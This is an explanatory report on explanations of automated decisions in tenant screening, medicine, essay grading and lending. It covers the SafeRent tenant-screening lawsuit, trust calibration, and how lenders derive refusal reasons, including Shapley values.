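# Explanations of AI decisions in housing, medicine and education: who needs them, and whether they help people check outputs and trust them appropriately

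## People who receive, use and challenge automated decisions

Landlords, lenders, hospitals, schools and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score, sort or label people, and then act on the results. Tenant-screening software turns an applicant's records into a number. Hospital software marks a patch on a scan as suspicious, and a university's software estimates the probability that a student wrote her own essay. A system's output is the score, label, diagnosis, mark or recommendation it produces. Many of these systems learned patterns from large sets of past cases instead of following written rules, so even their developers often cannot explain in plain terms why one applicant scored 640 and the next 580. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to provide these explanations. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have given people some rights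 to reasons when such a system contributes to a decision against them.

How useful an explanation is depends on who receives it and what that person has to do next. The decision maker is the person or organisation that acts on an output, such as a landlord, lender, doctor or examiner. The affected person is the one whose home, loan, treatment or grade is at stake, and who usually never uses the software.

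### What each side has to do

A landlord who receives a low score for an applicant must decide whether to act on it. It would help to know how often low scorers really stop paying rent, and whether anything about this applicant is unusual. The applicant usually hears about the score only after the refusal, and she first needs to check whether the records behind it are hers and up to date. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, explains her rights in *Review your rental background check*. A landlord who turns her down because of a background report must tell her so and name the company that compiled it, and she can dispute errors. When the CFPB analysed more than 24,000 complaints about tenant checks, it found companies failing to remove wrong, old or misleading records and failing to investigate disputes properly. Complaints come only from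 people with a grievance, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they do show what sort of mistake a renter should look for. If her records are accurate, she needs to know what to change before she applies for the next flat.

A doctor with a flagged scan has to decide whether to order a biopsy, and the patient has a decision to make too. In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) point out that people on the receiving end may want to choose whether such a system affects them, and that a patient who finds the doctor's AI-based recommendation unfair or untrustworthy may look for another doctor or clinic. She can only do that if someone has told her that the recommendation was based partly on AI.

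When software flags an essay as machine-written, the examiner must decide whether to open a case. A student who wrote the flagged essay herself wants the accusation withdrawn, so she needs something to show the person who can withdraw it. Advice on how to get a lower reading next time is no use to her. Advice on how to do better next time is useful to a student who got a poor machine mark for an essay she agrees was poor.

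In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) have names for the two students' aims. "Recourse" means changing a future decision, and "contestability" means having information that can support a demand to revoke a past one. Recourse presupposes that the decision was sound and that both sides want to cooperate. Someone who contests a decision suspects an error, and the organisation may prefer that she never finds it. One explanation will seldom serve both aims, because advice for next time has to concern things a person can change, such as work experience, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she can't, such as age or race. For Huang and Grote, information used to contest a decision need only show a serious possibility of error. That is enough to start a review, though getting the decision overturned may take more.

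Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, separates the question "Why this decision?" from "Was it correct?" A lender that cites a short credit history has answered the first question, but the applicant can't begin to answer the second until she sees the data or tests how changing an entry would affect the decision. Stewart coded 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions and found that challengers won 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, but only 1 of the 11 in which they had obtained none. This difference is very large, but it shouldn't carry much weight, because Stewart coded every case alone and acknowledges that litigated cases are a selected sample. In borderline cases, the coding rule also credited challengers with partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim, which people with strong cases can usually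 do even without access.

Researchers have drawn up many lists that match groups of people to kinds of explanation. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues review one in *Explainable AI* (2023) in which decision makers need grounds for trust, affected people need to judge whether they were treated fairly, regulators need to know that decisions are fair and safe, and developers need to find faults. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is guesswork. They interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, and only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The interviewees did need to know how a system fails and to be able to reach an engineer they trusted.

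### What people ask when they get the chance

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, twelve about each of two systems. One was the AMS algorithm, a statistical model that a private company built for Austria's public employment agency to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. It never went live, and privacy objections halted it in 2021. The other was a wristband that detects when an older person falls and raises an alarm. Some participants were people such systems make decisions about (job-seekers and retired people), and others were professionals who might use them (employment counsellors, care workers and a doctor). Each participant had two fifteen-minute rounds to question the interviewer before voting on whether to adopt the system. For the second round, the interviewer gave them a list of questions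 that earlier researchers had gathered from AI developers and designers.

The participants asked 388 questions. Nearly half, 187, were about the system itself: which facts about a person it used, what it could do and where it went wrong. Another 89 were about its use in practice, 69 about the background to its introduction and 43 about the data. Many of the 187 came up only after people saw the list, so the totals probably overstate how much technical detail they would have sought unprompted. The questions varied a good deal with the setting. Of 31 questions about which personal features a system considered, 28 were about the employment model, and one job-seeker asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" People asked whether they could shower in the wristband. Eleven of the twelve voted for the wristband, and five of twelve for the employment model.

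Nine people ended the study more confident in their vote, but only four felt they understood the system better. Six felt they understood it less, perhaps because the answers had made them aware of what they didn't know. However, nobody in the study had just received a refusal. Only six of the 388 questions were about how a system would handle a particular case, which is presumably what someone with a rejection letter would ask about first.

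### Forms of explanation

An explanation of a whole system describes how it behaves across all cases, including what data it uses, which inputs usually matter most, how often it makes mistakes and for whom. Developers sometimes put this into a model card, a short document on a system's performance and the choices they made in building it. An explanation of one output covers a single case and meets a different need. A hospital may be justified in buying a model because it is right 95 times in 100, but a patient can't learn from that figure whether the model is wrong about her.

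Explanations of single outputs commonly take four forms. A feature attribution lists how much each input raised or lowered the output: "The eviction filing took 40 points off your score, and your income added 15." One popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the person's data, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using the weights as the explanation. A heat map does something similar for images. For example, it might colour red the corner of a chest X-ray that most raised the pneumonia score.

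A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "You would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher." Software usually finds these explanations by searching for a small change that would reverse the result. But many of them can be true of the same refusal. A higher income, less debt or a different postcode might each have led to approval, and Huang and Grote worry that an organisation can choose the explanation that suits it.

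A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, such as "This essay earns 14 out of 20 because the argument is clear but the second half offers no evidence." Language models now often generate these rationales. They are the easiest form of explanation to read, but they give the reader the least idea whether the stated reasons had anything to do with the mark.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the way the system reached its output. For LIME, it is measured by the average squared difference between the simple sum's results and the real model's across the altered copies. An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful whether the output is right or wrong.

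### Three questions for checking an output

Verification means establishing whether a particular output is correct, or whether the system produced it correctly from correct inputs. Some researchers think explanations help people only when they make verification easier. It can involve checking whether the inputs were right, whether the system followed the stated rule, and whether the conclusion is true. In an example adapted from Huang and Grote, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt is too high relative to her income. The bank may have an outdated salary for her. It may have the right figures but use an incorrect formula for the ratio. Or the figures and formula may both be right, but Aisha would still have repaid the loan.

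Aisha is the best person to check the inputs, since she knows what she earns. A counterfactual might expose the mistake. If the bank says it would have approved a ratio below a certain figure, and she works out that hers is already below it, something is wrong with the record. But nothing ensures that she gets that counterfactual and not one about her savings. Huang and Grote have a plainer and much better remedy, which is to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, would add a chance to run the system again on corrected values. If the decision changes, the bank can defend the refusal only by rejecting its own model's result.

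The rule is harder to check from outside. Aisha can redo a ratio if the bank publishes the formula. But if a model learned its own patterns, the bank may have no rule to state beyond "we refuse applicants who score under 600". People can then check little more than whether the organisation ran the model it said it ran, on these inputs, with that cut-off, and usually only the organisation or an auditor can do this. Faithfulness matters a lot here, because an applicant given an unfaithful account would be checking a rule that the organisation didn't use.

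A system can follow its rule perfectly and still be wrong about someone, as Freiesleben and colleagues set out formally. Suppose the school's software uses measurements of an essay to estimate the probability that the student cheated, and the school accuses the student whenever that probability exceeds 0.95. Even if the probabilities are exactly right, up to one in twenty of the accused will be honest. An honest student can't clear herself by showing that the software malfunctioned, because it didn't. She needs evidence that the software never took in, such as drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history.

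Huang and Grote describe a similar medical case. A generally accurate model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that the model would not predict a high risk for a non-vegan whose data were otherwise the same. That is reasonable for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the reasoning doesn't apply to him. The explanation does help here, because he can use it to identify which assumption to challenge, but he needs to know a fair amount about iron, anaemia and his own condition to do so.

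Some conclusions can never be tested. A tenant whom the landlord turned away never gets the chance to pay the rent on time, whereas a biopsy can often settle a diagnosis, and a student either cheated or didn't. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest comparing equally accurate models as a partial substitute for a test. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training a model, and different choices give models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. Whichever decision her data warrant, at least 30 of the models are wrong. Unless the lender has some reason to think its chosen model is better than the rest, the chance that it misjudges her data is at least 30 per cent. Standard explanations don't include this figure, which an applicant would surely like to know.

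Standard explanations can establish less than people tend to assume. Suppose an applicant is refused a loan, and LIME indicates that asking for a bigger loan raised her chance of approval. That looks absurd and may well be a sign of a bad model. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her common sense is right and the explanation is close enough to the model, such a conflict shows only that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere among cases similar to hers. The decision to refuse her could still be correct.

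### Trust, reliance and calibration

Vereschak and colleagues adopt a standard definition from research on automation, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an output. Trust and reliance often don't match. For example, a nurse may distrust an alarm and still have to answer it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones.

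Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust or rely on outputs and how reliable those outputs are. The idea comes from studies of people operating industrial machinery and other automated systems. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers in this field counted trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness caused it. An invented example shows why calibration needs careful measurement. An AI system answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts or rejects each output, first without explanations and then with them. Because the questions are yes/no, rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer.

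| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 72 (90%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 14 (70%) | 19 (95%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 20 points | 2.5 points |
| Correct final answers, of 100 | 72 + 6 = 78 | 78 + 1 = 79 |

The explanations raised the user's accuracy slightly, but the user went from accepting 86 outputs to accepting 97 and barely distinguished correct outputs from incorrect ones. Under-reliance fell, over-reliance rose, and accuracy improved only because the system was right most of the time. If the system were right in only half the cases, the same user with the same habits would have an expected score of 60 out of 100 without explanations and about 51 with them. The user also fell short of complementary performance, in which person and system together do better than either alone, since accepting every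 output would have scored 80.

Matching the overall level of reliance to the system's accuracy isn't enough either, because it matters which outputs people accept. If a system was right 80 per cent of the time, a user who accepted 80 of its 100 outputs at random would look perfectly calibrated. But on average that user would accept 64 right outputs and reject 4 wrong ones, for a score of 68.

Published experiments often leave this out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies chosen because each had an objective measure of appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow right advice and resist wrong advice. Even so, only 8 reported under-reliance, while 13 reported over-reliance and 16 reported accuracy. Acceptance rates are also flawed because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, accepting an answer the user had already reached shows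 nothing about reliance. Some of the 14 wrong outputs in the example may be mistakes that the user would have made anyway. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies had people answer first, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Researchers can then count how often people switched from a wrong answer to right advice, and how often they kept a right answer despite wrong advice.

Twenty of the 22 studies also used lay people or online crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise, so a hospital should be cautious about applying the results to its radiologists. All these measures suit someone who can accept or reject an output, which a refused tenant cannot do. For her, the useful measurements are whether she found the error in her file and whether anyone corrected it.

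## A tenant rejected by a screening score

The right to correct errors helps only tenants whose files contain errors. Mary Louis, who had rented the same home in Malden, Massachusetts, for 17 years, already knew that her credit was poor. According to the housing magazine Shelterforce (2025), she said so when she applied for a bigger flat nearby, and the property manager told her that her son's good credit would make up for it. She spent more than two months uploading documents. On 27 May 2021 the management company, Metropolitan Management Group, emailed to say that an outside screening service "has denied your tenancy".

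The service was SafeRent Solutions, which rates rental applicants for landlords across the United States. Louis and another tenant, Monica Douglas, sued the company in 2022 and settled two years later. *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (Bedayn, 2024) describes the settlement as one of the first of its kind. Because there was no trial, much of what is publicly known about the score comes from allegations by the tenants' lawyers that no court has tested.

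### From debts and court records to a refusal

The lawyers, from the National Consumer Law Center (2022) and two other offices, described in their complaint how SafeRent scored rental applicants. The company gathered credit-bureau data, credit scores, and records of bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payments and evictions. Many of the debts had nothing to do with renting. Its Registry ScorePLUS formula weighted these items and combined them into a number between 200 and 800, which was supposed to measure the applicant's risk as a tenant. SafeRent didn't publish the weights. In its marketing, it told landlords that they could generally expect an applicant with a score of 395 to outperform one with 385.

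Each landlord then chose a cut-off, in consultation with SafeRent, but couldn't change the formula. In the lawyers' example, a landlord accepts anyone with 500 or more, rejects anyone below 450 and asks those in between for a larger deposit. SafeRent compared the score with the cut-off and sent back an instruction to accept, decline or accept with conditions. SafeRent Solutions (2022) described the process in much the same way in its court brief, so the two sides mainly disagreed about who was responsible for the result.

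The lawyers also alleged that landlords received only the score and the verdict. They quoted an email from someone at a property that used SafeRent, who wrote of rejected applicants, "We do not know why they were denied", except that the score was too low. The writer approved, believing this kept the process fair and protected applicants' privacy.

That allegation may be too sweeping. Metropolitan's email to Louis had a report attached, and Douglas's prospective landlord could tell her that she was refused because of her credit history and a housing-court record. Many other landlords could probably find out more if they looked. TechEquity's *Screened out of housing* (2024) surveyed 400 landlords in California, and almost two-thirds had received screening reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. Earlier research had found that most landlords also get the underlying background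 reports, but TechEquity's survey indicated that they often rely more heavily on the score alone.

On 6 July Louis offered Metropolitan references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for at least 16 years. Metropolitan replied four minutes later that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening, but that she was welcome to apply again when she felt the outcome would be different. Nobody told her what would change the outcome. The flat she eventually found cost $200 a month more and was in an area with more crime.

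### What Louis could have checked

A list of the debts and court cases behind the score would have let Louis spot a debt that belonged to someone else, or an eviction case that a landlord had filed and then dropped. Such mistakes are a serious problem because screening companies often collect court filings automatically and seldom check them by hand. According to Shelterforce, only 5.5 per cent of the eviction cases filed in Washington, D.C., in 2018 led to a formal eviction. A report that shows the filing but not how the case ended will make many tenants look worse than they are.

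Douglas's case shows how much it can help a tenant to know which record led to a rejection, because she could respond to it. She had been evicted, but she explained in her appeal that her landlord had wanted the flat for a relative, and that she had over 26 years of good history with another landlord. Her first appeal failed, but a second, which a local housing group helped her write, succeeded. She also needed that experienced help and a landlord who was willing to make an exception, which Louis's landlord was not.

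Checking whether SafeRent followed its own rule is much harder. Louis would have needed at least her score and Metropolitan's cut-off, and SafeRent Solutions pointed out that neither woman had stated either number in the lawsuit. With both numbers, she could have checked only whether her score was below the cut-off. She couldn't have recalculated the score without the weights.

Louis's best evidence against the conclusion that she would be too risky a tenant was her rent record, which Metropolitan wouldn't consider. Her lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center and elsewhere argued that credit scores are built to predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind on a loan, and that people treat rent differently from loans. They cited a 2019 Federal Reserve survey in which, among people who expected to leave at least one bill unpaid, 45 per cent expected to miss a credit card payment and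 23 per cent a rent or mortgage payment. SafeRent answered that the federal housing department's own handbook accepts credit checks as a way to judge whether an applicant can pay on time. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how well SafeRent's score predicted tenants' behaviour. Testing that would require comparing scores with what tenants went on to do, including some tenants who had scored below the cut-off.

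Douglas's tenancy is the closest thing to such a test in this case. She moved in despite her low score and, according to her lawyers, has paid her rent on time. But she is only one tenant, and her record was strong enough to win an appeal.

### The missing voucher

Louis had a housing voucher, a federal subsidy that a local housing authority pays directly to the landlord. It covered about 69 per cent of her rent. In Massachusetts in 2021, housing authorities paid landlords an average of $1,159 a month per voucher, while tenants spent an average of $423 on rent and utilities. If a tenant's income falls, the authority pays more. The lawyers alleged that SafeRent's formula did not factor in any of this.

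Suppose two people with identical debts apply for a flat at $1,500 a month. One would pay all the rent herself. The other has a voucher that covers 69 per cent of the rent, so the authority would pay the landlord $1,035 and she would pay $465. Each has a one-in-ten chance of missing her own payment in any month. On average, the landlord would lose $150 a month from the first tenant and $46.50 from the second, but a formula that ignores vouchers would give them the same score.

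It would also give them the same explanation. A feature attribution might list 60 points lost for overdue accounts and 25 for a short credit history. The voucher wouldn't appear, even with a zero beside it, because the software can divide the score only among the formula's inputs. LIME would vary the debts in its altered copies but never add a voucher. A counterfactual explanation might be that the second applicant would have passed with $3,000 less debt. All of these explanations could be perfectly faithful to the formula and still not reveal that the voucher was left out, because the fault is in what the formula was built to consider.

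An explanation like this can do harm by encouraging a voucher holder to spend months paying off store cards, when her better argument is that the landlord was never likely to lose most of the rent. In Huang and Grote's terms, it offers her recourse when she has grounds to contest the decision.

A complete list of the kinds of information in the formula could help an alert tenant notice that it leaves out housing vouchers. SafeRent's website named the main ones, and vouchers were not among them. But a tenant would have to know that the list was complete, and then think of something that wasn't on it. She might reasonably assume that the landlord was counting the voucher separately. The omission would be far easier to notice if the refusal included a sentence such as "This score takes no account of housing vouchers or landlords' references." Scoring the same application with and without a voucher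 would also reveal the omission, because the score wouldn't change, but only the company or someone it gives access to can run that test.

Louis's lawyers put their account together from SafeRent's marketing brochures, its website, emails from property managers and an exhibit from an earlier trial in Connecticut. An applicant with a rejection email and a few weeks to find a home is very unlikely to do the same.

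SafeRent Solutions defended using credit history for voucher holders on the grounds that the voucher pays only part of the rent, and a tenant with a poor record might not pay the rest. The authorities can waive a tenant's minimum share in hardship, but the landlord is still exposed if the tenant doesn't apply in time or they refuse the request. The landlord in the example still has $465 a month at risk, so it is fair to look at the debts, but the argument for leaving out the voucher is weak because a formula could easily include both.

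### What the law gives a rejected tenant

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the federal law on companies that compile reports about people, gives renters the notice and dispute rights that the CFPB describes. The landlord must give a rejected applicant the screening company's contact details and tell her that she can get a copy of its report. Screening companies must not report evictions more than seven years old.

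The Markup explains that the landlord doesn't have to hand over the report, so the tenant usually has to request it from the screening company. If she disputes an entry, the company has 30 days to respond, and the landlord may have let the flat to someone else by then. The same mistake can appear in the next landlord's report if that landlord uses a different company. There are roughly 2,000 screening companies, too many for a renter to check in advance.

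Louis got more than this minimum. Metropolitan emailed her the screening company's name and the report, and told her to call if anything in it looked wrong. But her lawsuit didn't depend on any error in the report. A right to correct mistakes doesn't help a tenant whose records are accurate but who objects that they are the wrong records to judge her by, or that the company ignored a better one.

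The duties that Shelterforce and The Markup describe concern the report and its accuracy. They don't require a screening company to explain how it turned the records into a score, whereas US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Tenants have struggled even to get their scores. A guide for renters from ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, has an entry for those whose screening company won't turn over their score. It warns that even finding out whether a score exists can be difficult, and that federal regulators don't review the models behind tenant scores as they do those behind credit scores.

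### Who made the decision

Metropolitan told Louis that the screening service had denied her tenancy, but SafeRent told the court that landlords make the decisions. It argued that landlords set the cut-offs and can make exceptions, as Douglas's landlord did.

Her lawyers brought the case mainly under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against discrimination in housing. They claimed disparate impact, which means that a practice harms a protected group disproportionately and has no adequate justification. They didn't accuse SafeRent of intending to discriminate. In October 2021 the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers, so a formula that relied heavily on credit history would tend to give Black and Hispanic applicants lower scores. SafeRent objected that these figures described the general public, didn't compare Black and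 Hispanic voucher holders with other voucher holders, and didn't show who got a flat. The objection is statistically sound, but only SafeRent and its customers had the data needed to answer it.

Judge Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, let the housing claims go ahead. The Fair Housing Act forbids making housing "unavailable" on grounds such as race, and she held that this wording isn't limited to those who make the final decision. On the lawyers' account, SafeRent alone controlled how it calculated the scores, and landlords picked their cut-offs without knowing the method. She found the general credit figures sufficient for this early stage. The tenants couldn't say how much weight the formula gave to credit history, but SafeRent had kept the weights secret, and she refused to penalise the tenants for that "informational disadvantage". She dismissed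 the claims under Massachusetts consumer-protection law because the tenants had not alleged conduct bad enough to count as unfair. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to treat the facts in the complaint as true, so the ruling established that tenants could bring such a case but did not decide whether SafeRent had discriminated.

A federal appeals court has since agreed with SafeRent about responsibility, in a case against the company under its former name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. Carmen Arroyo had applied to change flats in a building whose managers used CrimSAFE, the company's criminal-records product, so that her disabled son could live with her (Menashi, 2026, *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols*). In February 2026 the court held that the company couldn't be liable under the Fair Housing Act for blocking the move because, Law360 reports, it hadn't made the housing decision.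 The trial judge had also found for the company on that claim (Bryant, 2023, *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*).

The appeals court's rulings bind federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont but not in Massachusetts, and CrimSAFE is a different product from the SafeRent Score. Even so, an appeals court precedent carries more weight than one trial judge's ruling on untested allegations. The precedent leaves many tenants with a claim only against the landlord, who may not know why the score was low. By contrast, the European Union's highest court treats a credit score as a decision in itself if the lender draws strongly on it.

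### What the settlement changed

SafeRent settled in March 2024, and the court gave final approval on 20 November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* reports that SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, with up to $1.175 million for the rejected applicants and $1.1 million for their lawyers' fees and costs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) states that the settlement is not an admission of liability, and SafeRent still maintains that its scores comply with the law.

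The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts had to order SafeRent to search its own files for people who might be owed money. The court's *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024) required the company to supply the names of all Massachusetts applicants since May 2020 whose scores had led it to recommend "decline" or "accept with conditions". Some of them may have first learned from the resulting notice that a score had counted against them.

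For at least five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for an applicant who uses a voucher unless outside experts have validated the model for fairness. The restriction applies nationwide, according to eWeek. Bedayn reports that the tenants' side must agree to whoever validates a new score. Without a validated model, landlords receive only a voucher holder's background information and must judge it themselves. SafeRent must also train its customers in what its scores can't show about these applicants.

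So the settlement dealt with the unexplained score mostly by removing it. This probably helps someone like Louis more than an explanation would have, since a landlord with no verdict to defer to is more likely to read her references. But the landlord still sees her debts and may refuse her because of them. The terms the Clearinghouse lists include no duty to explain a score to an applicant, and SafeRent can still score people who don't have vouchers.

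### Screening rules in late 2026

Federal agencies have withdrawn much of their advice on tenant screening since the settlement. In April 2024 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had issued guidance on credit records, criminal records, eviction filings and AI. PolicyLink (2024), a research and advocacy group, noted that the guidance allowed for claims against both landlords and screening companies. HUD also encouraged landlords to check for themselves whether an applicant was likely to be a good tenant, and warned that rejecting everyone with a low credit score might be unlawful. The Trump administration removed the guidance from HUD's website in early 2025. That April the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, the legal basis of Louis's case.

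The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) followed on 12 May 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists dozens of documents withdrawn that day, including January 2024 opinions on background screening and on what companies must show people who ask for their records. The CFPB also withdrew guidance on matching records to people by name alone and on how thoroughly companies must investigate disputes. The Fair Credit Reporting Act remains in force, so a rejected tenant can still demand her report and dispute what it contains. But screening companies no longer have the regulator's current interpretation of those duties, and a tenant who gets an inadequate answer has less guidance to cite.

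It is hard to tell what effect this has had. Private fair-housing groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 discrimination complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). The Alliance says attempts to cut off federal funding forced most of the private groups to reduce their services, and it doesn't take the drop as a sign of less discrimination. For the first time since the reports began in 1996, HUD refused to share its figures.

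States and cities have done more, mainly by controlling what goes into the reports. By mid-2025 around 17 states had laws to seal some eviction records. California makes a case public only if the landlord wins within 60 days of filing. Colorado limits screening companies' use of credit history, income and criminal records. Some states have promoted reusable reports, which a renter can take from one landlord to the next. Upturn, another research and advocacy group, objects that three of the six states with laws on reusable reports don't require landlords to accept them. It also objects that these reports entrench credit and eviction records as a condition of getting a home.

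Philadelphia's 2021 law comes closest to what Louis needed. Landlords there must assess each applicant individually, give anyone they reject a copy of the screening report and allow seven days to correct it. If the tenant shows that the information was wrong, a landlord with more than five units in the city must offer her the next available unit. The individual assessment matters most in a case like hers, because it gives a tenant whose file is accurate but incomplete a reason to insist that someone look at her voucher and references. Advocates told Shelterforce that the law is good but the city has found it hard to enforce.

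## A mortgage applicant given reasons for refusal

If a mortgage lender, rather than a landlord, had turned Mary Louis down, it would have had to tell her why. Congress first passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to stop lenders discriminating against women, and amended it in 1976 to require reasons for refusals. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under the Act, gives the lender 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

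The reasons usually arrive as a few short phrases, which the industry calls reason codes, such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" on the regulation's sample form. Educating consumers was one of Congress's main aims in requiring them, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). The letters are also meant to expose discrimination and help people correct lenders' mistakes. A loan officer who rejects an application by hand can write down her reasons. When a model has produced a score, the lender has to work out which reasons explain it, and there is more than one defensible way to do that.

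### Turning a score into reasons

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with three factors. The lender awards up to 60 points for low debt, 70 for credit history and 40 for income, and approves anyone who reaches 110. An applicant gets 20 for debt, 25 for history and 30 for income. Her total is 75, so the lender refuses her and must then work out which factor was the main reason.

It needs a baseline for that, meaning a set of scores to compare with hers. One obvious baseline is the maximum score. She fell short of it by 40 points for debt, 45 for history and 10 for income, so the letter would put history first. But the applicants this lender approves average 58 points for debt, 40 for history and 38 for income. She is below those averages by 38 points for debt, 15 for history and 8 for income, which puts debt first by a wide margin. Even approved applicants average only 40 out of 70 for history,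 so her low score there distinguishes her from them much less.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who work at Wells Fargo, a large lender, report in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that applicants are commonly compared with a baseline of maximum or near-maximum values. They think something like the median is arguably more reasonable. They are probably right, because when the baseline is the maximum, the factor worth the most points will tend to come out as the main reason for refusal for almost everyone.

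The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the notice rules, describes two acceptable methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, or with the average for all applicants. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either. The average for all approved applicants is neither of these averages, since in this example it adds up to 136 points, far above the cut-off. Suppose also that people who only just pass average 36 points for debt, 45 for history and 31 for income, and that all applicants average 45, 36 and 34 respectively.

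| Baseline (debt, history, income) | Debt shortfall | History shortfall | Income shortfall | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum points (60, 70, 40) | 40 | 45 | 10 | History |
| All approved applicants (58, 40, 38) | 38 | 15 | 8 | Debt |
| All applicants (45, 36, 34) | 25 | 11 | 4 | Debt |
| Applicants just above the cut-off (36, 45, 31) | 16 | 20 | 1 | History |

On these figures the CFPB's two methods produce different main reasons, and the lender may use either. With only three factors, the applicant would probably see all of them in some order. Real models use many more, and although the regulation sets no maximum number of reasons, the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether the letter mentions a factor. An applicant who plans to reapply would learn most from the comparison with people just above the cut-off, since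 she has to match them to be approved.

Some refusals can be explained without a baseline. If a lender automatically rejects anyone with a bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason. If a loan officer rejects an application that had already passed the scoring stage, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.

### Shapley values

A scorecard adds up points, so it is easy to say how many points an applicant lost on each factor. In machine-learning models, factors often interact. Suppose a model rates risk from 0 to 100 and the lender refuses anyone above 35. The model rates a person with low debt and a clean payment record at 10, a person with high debt and a clean record at 20, and a person with low debt and missed payments at 30. Someone with both high debt and missed payments gets 70, well above the 40 they would get if the two effects were added together.

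An applicant with both high debt and missed payments is 60 points above the person with neither. If the lender starts from that person and adds the high debt first, the debt accounts for 10 points and the missed payments for the other 50. If it adds the missed payments first, they account for 20 and the debt for 40. There is no reason to prefer one order, so the economist Lloyd Shapley's solution is to average over all of them. He devised it in 1953 for dividing the gains from a cooperative game. Debt gets (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 points and missed payments get (50 + 20) / 2 = 35, which add up to the full 60.

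For a model with K factors, the share of factor k is

φₖ = Σ { |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K! } × { v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) }

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The term v(S) is the model's output for an imaginary person who has the refused applicant's values for the factors in S and a reference applicant's values for all the rest. So the second pair of curly brackets is the change in the output when factor k also switches to the refused applicant's value. The fraction before it is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. With two factors, each fraction is one half, which gives the simple average above.

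This method of using a single reference applicant is called Baseline Shapley, and Nair and colleagues adapted it to credit refusals. The lender only has to run the model on every mixture of the two applicants' data. Three factors make eight mixtures, but twenty make more than a million, so the calculation is easier if the model lets only two or three factors interact at a time. SHAP, a more widely used version, averages over many people's data instead of using one reference applicant, and usually relies on approximations.

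Shapley values divide the effect of an interaction between factors, but they still depend on the choice of baseline. On the three-factor scorecard they equal the shortfalls in the table, so the main reason still switches between debt and history. The switch is even starker in the risk model, where three kinds of applicant pass and any of them could serve as the reference. Compared with an approved applicant who also missed payments, the refused applicant is 40 points worse, entirely because of debt. Compared with one who also has high debt, she is 50 points worse, entirely because of missed payments.

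The same thing happened in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026), which used simulated credit-bureau records. One simulated applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53 per cent of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When Sudjianto and Burakov compared her with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, her late payments contributed most to her worse score. They then kept her record and the model the same but compared her with passing applicants whose payment records were more like hers. Those applicants used only 27 per cent of their revolving credit on average, and her use of revolving credit now contributed most.

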